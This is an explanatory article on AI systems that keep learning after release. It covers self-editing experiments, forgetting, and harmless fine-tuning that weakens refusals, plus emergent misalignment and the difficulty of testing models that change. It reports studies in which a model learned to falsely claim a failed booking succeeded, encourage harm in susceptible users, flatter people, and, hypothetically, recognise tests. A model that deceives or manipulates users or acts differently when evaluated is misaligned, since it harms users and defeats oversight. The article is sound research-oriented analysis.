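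The model's edits showed little sign of being well informed. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, and the program kept only 12% of the rest. When the list of weights was in layer order, 62% of the valid edits went to the first layer on the list. For one edit, the model's entire explanation was "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from an answer to a practice question. On the easier problems, a program that made random edits under the same rules did as well as the model, with a best score of 32.8% against the model's 31.9%. On the harder problems, the model did better than chance.

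Ling and colleagues explain that such crude edits can work because the original model got stuck repeating itself and failed to finish about 90% of its answers, so anything that broke the repetition raised the score. The gate also let bad edits through. In one version, it used two batches of 32 questions and kept any edit that produced at least one more correct answer in total without lowering the score on either batch. If every question had the same 12% chance of a correct answer, an edit with no effect would pass about three times in ten by luck. In practice, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate questions.

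Zhang and Li used a stricter test for accepting changes and let the changes accumulate. In each generation, a model with 27 billion weights wrote eight candidate edits in separate sessions. A program tested them on 500 problems withheld from the model, merged the best one if it improved the score, and had the edited model write the next generation's edits. Accuracy on these problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The first four generations added 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, and the fifth produced no acceptable edit.

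Accuracy rose by 1.45 points on another 500 problems that were not used for selection. A smaller gain is expected on these, because picking the best of eight candidates on the same problems each time partly selects for luck. Zhang and Li give no margin of error for the 1.45 points. Their instructions to the model also suggested the typical form of an edit, so the idea did not come entirely from the model.

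### Who takes each decision

| System | Which data count | When to train or edit | What to change | Whether it passes | When it goes live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's fraud model | Staff | Staff | Gradient descent | Staff | Staff |
| Monolith | Standing rule | Continuously | Gradient descent | No test described for each update | About every minute |
| Cursor Tab | Reward rule | Every 1.5–2 hours | Gradient descent | No test described | Every 1.5–2 hours |
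| Composer | Reward rule, revised by staff | About every 5 hours | Gradient descent | Automated tests, perhaps also staff | Up to every 5 hours |
| SEAL | The model | Researchers | Gradient descent, with some settings from the model | No lasting update to approve | Not deployed |
| Fan and colleagues' 27B model | Researchers, then the model | Researchers | The model | Fixed test, then the model | Not deployed |
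| Self-WSP | Fixed program | Fixed program | The model | Fixed program | Not deployed |
| Recursive Self-Editing | Fixed program, then the model | Fixed program | The model | Fixed program, on hidden problems | Not deployed |

No system in the table both releases updates automatically and has a model choose the changes. The commercial systems release updates automatically, but gradient descent determines the changes. The model chooses them in the November experiments, where no changes are released to users.

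Fan and colleagues call for human approval, which would come after each self-made model is evaluated for safety as well as for the task. The tests in these experiments mostly measured mathematics, and Ling and colleagues warn that self-editing may introduce behaviour that such tests do not measure. A person would have to approve about five models a day at Composer's pace, which is feasible if the evaluation is fast, and 1,440 a day at Monolith's pace.

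## How updates change behaviour that nobody meant to change

An update can pass its release gate and still change behaviour that the gate doesn't measure. One cause is interference. A neural network uses the same weights for everything it does, so an update that improves one answer can also alter others. The other cause is feedback in systems that learn from their own use. The system's behaviour affects what people do, and what they do becomes its next training data.

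### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Suppose a model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. In task A, the inputs are (1, 0) and the correct output is 1. In task B, the inputs are (1, 1) and the correct output is 0. After training on A, the weights are (1, 0), which give the correct output for A but an output of 1 for B. Training on B then lowers both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (0.5, −0.5). The model now gets B right, but its output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

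The weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks. Gradient descent missed them because the loss it was reducing measured only task B.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick et al., 2016) describes catastrophic forgetting as an abrupt loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on several tasks in sequence, because training on the new task changes weights that the old one needs. A developer who trains once on a fixed dataset can avoid the problem by shuffling all the tasks together. But a system that learns from live use trains on whatever users bring that week, so it can lose abilities that nobody used during that time.

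### Three remedies and their costs

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight model, alternating between A and B leads to (1, −1). OpenAI Five's games against its older versions served the same purpose. Replay takes extra computing time, and it protects only what the stored examples cover. The developer also has to keep the old data, which is awkward if users have asked to have it deleted. A company that adapts someone else's model can't use replay if it never had the old data.

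Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no old examples during the new training. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before:

*L*(*θ*) = *L*_B(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

Here *L*_B is the loss on the new task, *θ*ᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, *a*ᵢ is its value after training on the old task, *F*ᵢ estimates how strongly the old task depends on that weight, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, only the first weight matters for task A, so *F*₁ = 1 and *F*₂ = 0. Training on B can then change the second weight freely, and the weights end at (1, −1). If the penalty protected both weights equally, with *λ* = 1, they would end at (⅔, −⅓) and the model would get both tasks wrong.

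Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the method on image-recognition tasks using shuffled or rotated pictures of digits, in a paper with the same title as the original. The method greatly reduced forgetting compared with training without a penalty, but made the network slightly less efficient at learning new tasks. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review, calls the method promising but says several questions about its theory and wider use remain unresolved.

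The penalty also keeps retraining from fully correcting answers that have become wrong. If the correct output for task A changes from 1 to 0, retraining with *λ* = 1 moves the output only to 0.5.

A third remedy is to freeze the main weights and train a separate add-on, such as a low-rank adapter, for each new task. Switching the add-on off restores the old behaviour exactly. But the software has to choose the right add-on for each request, and every combination of model and add-on needs its own tests. An active add-on also contributes to every answer, including answers unrelated to its task.

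### Facts that models learned and lost

*Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Meta AI, shows how little protection an add-on may give while it is active. The researchers taught language models deliberately false statements from CounterFact, a standard collection. They separately tested acquisition (whether the model learned a statement), retention (whether it still recalled the statement at the end of the sequence of updates) and locality (whether its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same).

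The researchers trained low-rank adapters on small models in six settings. In each run, they taught the model only four facts, one after another. The adapters passed the acquisition test in all six settings but did not pass the retention or locality test in any of them.

The retention failures had different causes. In four settings, the model had lost almost all the facts it learned by the end. With one version of the Pythia model, for example, 81% of the test cases initially met the standard for learning, but fewer than 1% of those lasted. In the other two settings, which used GPT-2 models, most of the learned facts lasted, but only 5% to 8% of the cases had met the standard, below the 20% minimum that Zhao and colleagues required. The success rate on unrelated questions fell by 31 to 53 percentage points, more than the 5 points the researchers would have tolerated.

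MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which calculate a targeted change to certain weights for each batch of facts, did better, passing all three tests in some of the CounterFact experiments. A related method, ROME, passed the retention test at all 13 settings tried but failed the locality test at every one. MEMIT's success did not carry over to facts from recent Wikipedia pages. There, the success rate on unrelated questions fell by 43 points, compared with about 2 points in one of the CounterFact tests.

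So the failures are not inevitable, but a method that works on one set of facts can damage a model on another. The models are all far smaller than those in commercial chatbots, and the researchers selected the adapter settings, so we can't use the six failures out of six to estimate how often adapters fail in general. The experiment still shows that a model can score perfectly on a test straight after an update, even though the change will not last and will affect other behaviour.

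### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a very long time can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn anything new. Researchers can detect forgetting by checking whether the network does worse on an old task, but to detect a loss of plasticity they have to train it on a new task and check whether it learns less well than a fresh network given the same training.

One cause is dormant units. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's weights drift so far that its total input is negative for every example, its output and the gradient for its weights are always zero. Gradient descent can no longer change those weights, and the network has effectively lost a unit.

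Dohare and colleagues, in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), demonstrated loss of plasticity on a sequence of thousands of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The loss could be severe, though some existing methods reduced it substantially. One of these, Shrink and Perturb, repeatedly shrinks all the weights and adds a little random noise. In a 2024 article, Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps giving some units fresh random weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues, in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), report that researchers have also linked loss of plasticity to growing weights and to changes in the curvature of the loss function.

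Loss of plasticity might be one reason OpenAI Five levelled off below an agent trained from scratch, but the comparison doesn't isolate it from other causes. In a system that updates itself, loss of plasticity matters most when something goes wrong. Rao and colleagues point out that corrective training may stop working on a network that has lost its plasticity, and that too much plasticity may make good behaviour easy to undo.

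### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, usually near the end of training, and later updates can undo some of that training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues further trained two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent the models harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers.

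After one pass of training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of requests that got a highly harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on another dataset, Dolly, had a similar effect. Refusals of requests about malware and fraud were among those that weakened most. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse.

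Qi and colleagues also tried a form of replay. When they mixed 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 500 examples the rate was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, so adding more did not bring it back to 5.5%.

The problem has persisted in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did. Its method, which is designed to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, prevented much of the loss. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same weakness in models that take spoken input.

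*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates why training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. In the worst of its experiments, training on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from nearly zero to 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a test of general ability would have missed most of the damage. The researchers got similar results with the examples that conflicted most with refusing, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. A few unusual examples pushing the weights in a direction that conflicts with refusing therefore don't explain the damage, and removing them would not solve the problem.

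Their own explanation is that the model still recognises a harmful request but no longer refuses it as a result. They measured, at each layer, how strongly the model's internal state favoured the opening words of a refusal over those of a compliant answer. After the harmless training, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. The audio study also found that models could still detect harmful requests after training had suppressed their refusals.

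This would explain why the damage is easy to repair. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a few examples of refusals restored the behaviour, and starting the model's answer with a fixed, refusal-like phrase halved the success of harmful requests without changing the weights. But by their measure, the harmless training had also made refusals 11 times as sensitive to small changes in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for the science questions, so the next update could do more damage than the last. Training a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights helped with small amounts of data, but it helped less as the amount grew.

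### From a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour

An update can do more than weaken refusals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. According to the summary in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

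A model that has lost its refusals answers harmful requests it used to decline, whereas a model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Such a model may do no worse than before on a standard test of harmful requests. Rao and colleagues ran such a test on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal. A developer who checks only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

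Others have reproduced the effect many times. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each on questions outside the subject of its training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused the effect, not the subject or the extra training.

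The effect can pass through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. This could make the second model misaligned too. Developers who train new models on the answers of old ones, as OpenAI did when its models' habit of mentioning goblins spread, may therefore not find the fault by inspecting the examples.

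Researchers disagree about how broad and robust the effect is. Many studies use a few dozen questions or fewer and have another language model judge the answers. The measured rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off, and it can include models that have become less capable rather than malicious. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread as broad but uneven across questions. Domingues and colleagues found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so their study can't show how much the results would vary by chance.

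Rao and colleagues found that a difference in answer length can make retraining look more effective than it is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the bad advice, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid improvement disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

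Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some think training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already present in the model, others that the model picks up the intent implied by the data, and others that the training process itself is responsible. The internal states of models trained on different kinds of bad advice had shifted in similar directions, which suggested a shared cause. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that this similarity did not extend to models trained on code. Taking the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removing it from a differently trained model even made the second model more misaligned. The paper concludes that the effect depends on the training data and may not occur in every setting.

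A live system would rarely train on data as concentrated as that of Betley and colleagues, who used only insecure code. Programmers may accept insecure suggestions without noticing, but these would be mixed with a lot of sound code. The experiments show that a narrow fault can spread widely, but they do not show that it usually does so in a product.

### When predictions change the outcome

Interference can occur even when the training data are fixed, but a system that learns from use also changes the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because its model rates the borrower as risky. The higher payments make the borrower more likely to default, and a default then enters the next training set as evidence that the rating was right.

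Perdomo and colleagues write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results when a model with weights *θ* is in use. Retraining then follows the rule

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*), with the data *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

The new model is the best one for the data that the old model produced. If retraining returns the same model, that model is performatively stable.

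Whether repeated retraining settles at a stable model depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, *ε*, limits how far the data can shift when the weights change by a given distance. The loss must curve upwards by at least *γ* everywhere, and *β* limits how fast its gradient can change as the weights or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that after each retraining, any two models end up at most *εβ*/*γ* times as far apart as before. If

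*ε* < *γ*/*β*

this factor is below 1, so every starting point leads to the same stable model. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

Take a video site that predicts how many hours of cooking videos a user will watch per week. Without recommendations, the user would watch one hour. The site recommends more of these videos the higher its prediction is, and each predicted hour adds *ε* hours of viewing. If the site retrains on what it has just observed, the predictions follow

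*θ*(*t*+1) = 1 + *εθ*(*t*)

With the squared loss from the earlier examples, *β* and *γ* are both 1, so the condition is *ε* < 1. If *ε* = 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, the next four are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and later ones approach 2. If *ε* = 1.2, the next four are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and later ones grow without limit. After 20 rounds, the prediction is 187 hours a week, which is impossible because a week has only 168 hours. Real viewing would level off before that, at a point the formula doesn't give.

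The case that settles can also be a problem. At *θ* = 2, the user watches twice as much as they would have without the recommendations, but an accuracy check would not reveal this because the prediction is exactly right. Stability means that the model fits the behaviour it helped to create, which may not be what anybody wanted.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With suitable numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is correct. A model that predicts 83% pushes the true probability up to about 77%. Its prediction is too high, but its average loss is slightly lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A system that takes the effects of its predictions into account when minimising loss can therefore lower its loss by making people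 more predictable.

The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but users also change for reasons unrelated to the model. It also requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which a neural network's loss doesn't do as a function of its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gets closer to practice by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. Users react to a model's outputs, and two different sets of weights can produce the same outputs.

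*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proved that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it uses data from several earlier rounds than when it uses only the latest round. Suppose a traffic app's warnings put drivers off a road, so that when the app forecasts congestion of *θ*, measured relative to its normal level, the actual congestion is 1 − 1.2*θ*. If the app learns only from the latest round, its forecasts swing more and more widely: 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49. If it gives equal weight to the last two rounds, the swings die down and the forecast settles at about 0.45. Old data would not make the predictions settle for the video site with *ε* = 1.2, though. Those predictions all err in the same direction, so averaging would only slow their growth.

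### Training on users' approval

A chatbot can influence its own feedback more directly than a traffic forecast can, because it talks to the people who rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on such ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, whose reactions served as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings and used the new version in the next round.

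In the conversations, users discussed personal problems with a therapy chatbot, asked for help with a booking, sought advice about a risky action or asked political questions. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error message, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement. Similar effects appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

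Williams and colleagues first simulated therapy users who all rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. They then made only some users susceptible and added hints about the difference to the background text. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

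Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement +1 and good advice −1, while everyone else does the opposite. If the model gives everyone good advice, its average rating is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. If it encourages everyone, the average is −0.96. If it can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it rates +1, the average is 1. Training therefore favours targeting the susceptible users, although this raises the average rating by only 0.04 and most users notice no change.

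Two safeguards had limited success. Mixing general safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and more often steered users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

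Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem. For the therapy model with 2% susceptible users, the scores were no different from before training. The safety examples improved some scores without making the therapy model much less harmful. General tests rarely include the cues that trigger the behaviour, so they are less likely to detect harm that is narrowly targeted.

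Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided which ones would reward harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. But its main result holds even if few people would, and people do sometimes rate an answer before they know its consequences. Williams and colleagues also cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince people that wrong answers were right.

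Real products have since shown parts of the pattern. Cursor's Composer asked needless questions, and GPT-4o flattered users after an update. OpenAI described the flattery as a general tendency, so the episode supports the finding that training on approval can produce sycophancy, but not the finding about targeting.

### Tay and hostile users

Users may also corrupt a system's feedback on purpose. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users got it to post racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by users who exploited a vulnerability.

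The public record doesn't establish that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racism from its users, though it is often cited as an example of this. Some of its worst messages came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed after a certain command, which requires no learning. Microsoft had said Tay would get smarter through conversation, but its public explanation did not specify what changed. Tay may have reused phrases from the current conversation, stored users' messages and drawn on them later, or updated its weights. Only in the last case would Microsoft have had to restore an earlier checkpoint or retrain the model to undo the change.

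Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users will quickly find and exploit an open channel into a public system, but weak evidence about online learning. If such a system does train on its conversations, a small group can have a large influence. For example, if 1% of users each send 100 times as many messages as an ordinary user, they produce about half of the data. Limiting each account to an ordinary user's volume would bring their share back to 1%, unless they open more accounts.

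## Testing and approving a system that changes

Testing before release assumes that the model people use is the one the testers examined. This is roughly true for a frozen model, though its memory store and instructions can change. A government institute can test the model, write a report and rely on it until the developer ships a new version. If a system keeps training on data from its use, the report covers only the version the institute received, and users may have a later one within hours.

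### CodeBot after six months

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about a coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

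Over the next six months, CodeBot gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities as security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Other users push back when it refuses a request, often because they are testing their own systems. If training favours answers that satisfy users, CodeBot learns that people who push back usually have a good reason, and it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more carefully than other questions. Even repeating the original tests would then give a misleading result.

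Nobody has built CodeBot, so these outcomes are only possibilities. The loss of refusals has the best experimental support, because Qi et al. and Guo et al. both measured it after training on harmless data, though not in a live product. The idea that CodeBot would learn to spot tests is more speculative. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also considers continual learning at scale some way off for frontier models.

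Cursor's Composer is the closest real product to CodeBot, but Cursor runs each new checkpoint through test suites before releasing it. The original test results still go out of date, but new ones replace them every few hours. The protection this gives depends on how often the tests miss a problem.

### A small risk taken 144 times

Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that the release gate misses, and that the updates are independent of one another. At one update every five hours, there are 144 updates in 30 days. The chance of at least one missed fault is

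1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.76

or about 76%. A developer that released a single version in the same month, with the same gate, would face a 1% risk. To bring the monthly risk down to 5% while releasing every five hours, the developer would need a gate that let a fault through only about once in 2,800 updates.

The 1% figure is invented, and a small update may well be safer than a large one. Real faults are also not independent. If a badly designed reward causes most of them, they will tend to cluster, which makes a month with no faults more likely but a bad month worse. The calculation also leaves out how long a fault lasts. The next update, five hours later, might remove the fault or make it worse, because training continues from the faulty checkpoint.

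Faults can also build up in steps too small for the gate to detect. If each update lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, a gate that compares each version only with the one before it will probably pass all 144, even though accuracy has fallen by 14.4 points. A developer can avoid this by also comparing every version with the original. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the software that plans a self-driving car's movements, scores each update against the starting checkpoint. It also counts the driving situations in which performance has got worse and reports the worst stage in the sequence, which an average or final score could obscure. The three earlier driving benchmarks and protocols it is compared with do none of this.

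Infrequent testing can also miss a temporary drop in performance. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested image-recognition networks after every update and found that performance dropped sharply just after a network started a new task. If the network recovers before the next scheduled test, the tester never sees the drop, but anyone who used the system in the meantime would have. Testing after every update takes a lot of computing time, and the number of tests grows with the number of tasks. The paper suggests testing less often or using a sample of each test set, but both make brief or rare faults easier to miss.

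### What 300 clean trials show

The 1% in the last calculation was the chance that an update contains a fault. Testers also need to know how often a given model fails, but a test with no failures provides less information about that rate than one might expect.

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. A model that failed 1% of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing this test. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but cannot conclude that it is zero. A model that fails 0.5% of the time would pass about 22% of the time, and if it then received a million such requests, it would give about 5,000 harmful answers.

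After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, and would need to repeat them after each update. The trials also have to resemble real use, because no number of them will reveal failures that come from an unusual kind of request the test leaves out.

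Reusing the same 300 requests for every update weakens the result further. Suppose a model fails on 2% of all harmful requests, or about six of the 300. The developer trains it on those six, and the next version passes. The training may have corrected those six answers without fixing the underlying weakness, in which case the new version would still fail on nearly 2% of other harmful requests. A fresh set of 300 would reveal at least one failure more than 99% of the time.

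The same thing can happen without anyone training on the test if the developer keeps whichever versions score best on it. In Zhang and Li's self-editing experiment, for example, the gain was smaller on problems that weren't used to choose the edits. The usual remedy is to keep some test questions out of training and selection, but this works only until someone uses the results to choose between versions. At Composer's pace, using 300 new questions for every update would require 43,200 questions a month.

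In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 talk that she updated in February 2026, Chan argues that current evaluation methods are too expensive to run continually. In one of her hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model, which updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day, and testing each one 300 times would take 216 million trials a day. Software could run that many simple tests, though at some expense, but experts who spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model could not test every version.

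Chan also warns that models might adapt to evaluations that developers run repeatedly, especially if the models learn from the test conversations. Testers can prevent this direct learning by testing a copy with learning switched off. Models can still adapt to the evaluations if the developer uses the results to decide which versions to keep.

### Staying close to the tested version

If nobody can fully test every version, a developer might at least keep later versions close to a tested one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a limit on how far a deployed model may move from its evaluated state, with an automatic re-evaluation if it exceeds that limit. Deciding how to measure the distance is difficult.

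The distance between two sets of weights is easy to calculate but a poor guide to behaviour. GPT-6 Astra greatly raised a small model's mathematics score by changing a tiny fraction of its weights. Conversely, OpenAI enlarged OpenAI Five's network without changing how it played.

Comparing the two versions' answers is better, but the result depends on which questions the tester asks and what the tester counts. For example, GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell only slightly between its two 2023 versions, although about one answer in eight changed. That update might have passed a limit on the drop in accuracy but failed a limit on the share of changed answers. An overall limit can also miss changes concentrated in one topic. If a rule allows 1% of answers to differ, that 1% could include every refusal to help with a particular weapon.

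The distance could also be measured inside the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine modifies itself. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, for example, software could check them after every batch of updates and might detect damage before the model's answers changed. But the methods for finding such features were designed for models that stay the same, and nobody has a mature way to follow the features through training. A check on recognition alone would also have passed Guo and colleagues' models, which still recognised harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them.

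A model may stay within a distance limit and still change in a way that matters, so the limit is most useful as a signal for the developer to test again.

### Separating the parts that learn

A developer could also freeze some parts of a system, including those responsible for safety, and let the rest learn. This is hard in a language model because no separate set of weights holds the safety training. Freezing all the original weights and training an add-on doesn't solve the problem, because the add-on, when active, can make unrelated answers worse, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

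The separation works better if the fixed part is outside the model and can overrule it. Engineers have long used a design called Simplex, in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over when a more capable but less trusted one gets too close to a safety limit. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies the design to a walking robot that keeps learning. A real robot went through 20 rounds of learning, and the paper reports its body height and forward speed for four of them. Both stayed within safe limits in those four rounds. The robot also learned faster and more steadily than one that learned without the backup.

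Four rounds with one robot are a small sample, but regardless of sample size, the engineers can analyse the backup controller once and the analysis stays valid, because the controller doesn't learn. They can also set safety limits as numbers, such as a minimum body height below which the robot is about to fall. Nobody can define such a limit for bad advice or subtle flattery. For a coding agent, the fixed part could still block certain actions, such as deleting a customer's database or sending data outside the company, whatever the model has learned.

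### Updates within the rounding range

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to update a model without changing the file that others have tested. It points out that test reports, security reviews and sometimes outside certification apply only to the exact contents of a released file. Ordinary training produces a different file, so the tests, reviews and any certification have to be redone.

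Their method makes use of rounding. To save memory, developers often store each weight as one of only 16 levels, which takes four bits, together with a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart and a weight is stored as 0.3. Any value between 0.25 and 0.35 would round to 0.3. In-cell learning lets the weight move within this range and nowhere else:

*w* = *ŵ* + *M* tanh(*u*)

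Here *ŵ* is the stored value, *M* is the distance to the nearer edge of the range minus a small safety margin, and *u* is a number that training can adjust freely. Because tanh gives a result between −1 and 1, *w* stays between 0.25 and 0.35 whatever the value of *u*, and rounding *w* gives 0.3 again.

The update is a separate file, so removing it restores the original model. For a model with 27 billion weights, the update takes up 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 12.2 for the original. Liu and colleagues checked every weight that the method covers, and rounding returned the original file in all but two of their runs. In each of those two, one weight out of 1.4 billion had moved out of its range. The models learned 83% to 99% of the real-world facts in the training material, so the ranges are wide enough to hold useful information.

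The ranges are also wide enough that a badly damaged model can stay within them. In one run, training had already gone badly wrong before the researchers moved the weights back into their ranges. Every weight then passed the check, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2.1 million, compared with below 30 for a working model. In a less extreme case, a sequence of six updates lowered scores on three general tests by 3.0 to 4.7 points and on a fourth, HellaSwag, by 13.7 points. The researchers also estimated in advance how much the model's behaviour would drift, but their estimate was too low by a factor of 16 to 383.

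Liu and colleagues say clearly that the original model's test results do not apply to the updated one. They offer a fixed reference point and a reliable way to return to it. Both are useful, since a developer who overwrites weights without keeping checkpoints may have neither. But the range comes from rounding, not from any safety test, so describing an updated model as "within the certified file" would mislead a buyer.

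With this method, each update also leaves less room for later ones. In the smaller models, an update typically left 78% to 85% of the remaining room. At 80% per update, about 11% of the original room remains after ten updates. The developer can restore the room by rounding the updated weights to new stored values. Doing so changed between 1% and 35% of the stored levels, and it produces a new file, which the researchers treat as a new major version that the developer has to declare and measure again.

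### Letting the system learn before release

All these proposals try to limit change, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a system will change and want evaluators to find out beforehand what it might become. They propose trajectory elicitation sandboxes, which are test environments where a system learns over a long period and many sessions. Evaluators follow the system's behavioural trajectory, meaning how its capabilities and tendencies change as it gains experience.

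The evaluators run many copies of the system in parallel and give them different experiences. They can write the inputs themselves, including hostile ones, or use simulated users who react to what the system does. If the system can choose its own next step, such as which tool to use, the sandbox has to allow that. Each copy then gets feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or its own review of its work, and updates itself as it would after release. At regular intervals the evaluators pause learning while they test each copy, so that it doesn't learn from the tests.

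Evaluators might run 100 copies of CodeBot, some with security researchers, some with impatient users and some with attackers, and test each copy's refusals after every 1,000 updates. If refusals weakened in 30 of the copies, the developer would know about the problem before release and could see which experiences caused it. The results could also help train software that forecasts how a deployed system will change.

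The paper proposes such a sandbox but does not report building one. Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users worked in a similar way on a small scale, and exposed manipulation that a test of the original model would not have shown. Evaluators could still miss such behaviour if it affects few people. If 2% of a population were susceptible, a random sample of 50 simulated users would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users.

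A sandbox also needs realistic simulated users, and Cursor began training on live use because it found users so hard to simulate. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a system might notice it is being tested and act differently. They also point out that testing can prove a danger exists with a single bad trajectory but can't rule one out, however many good trajectories it produces.

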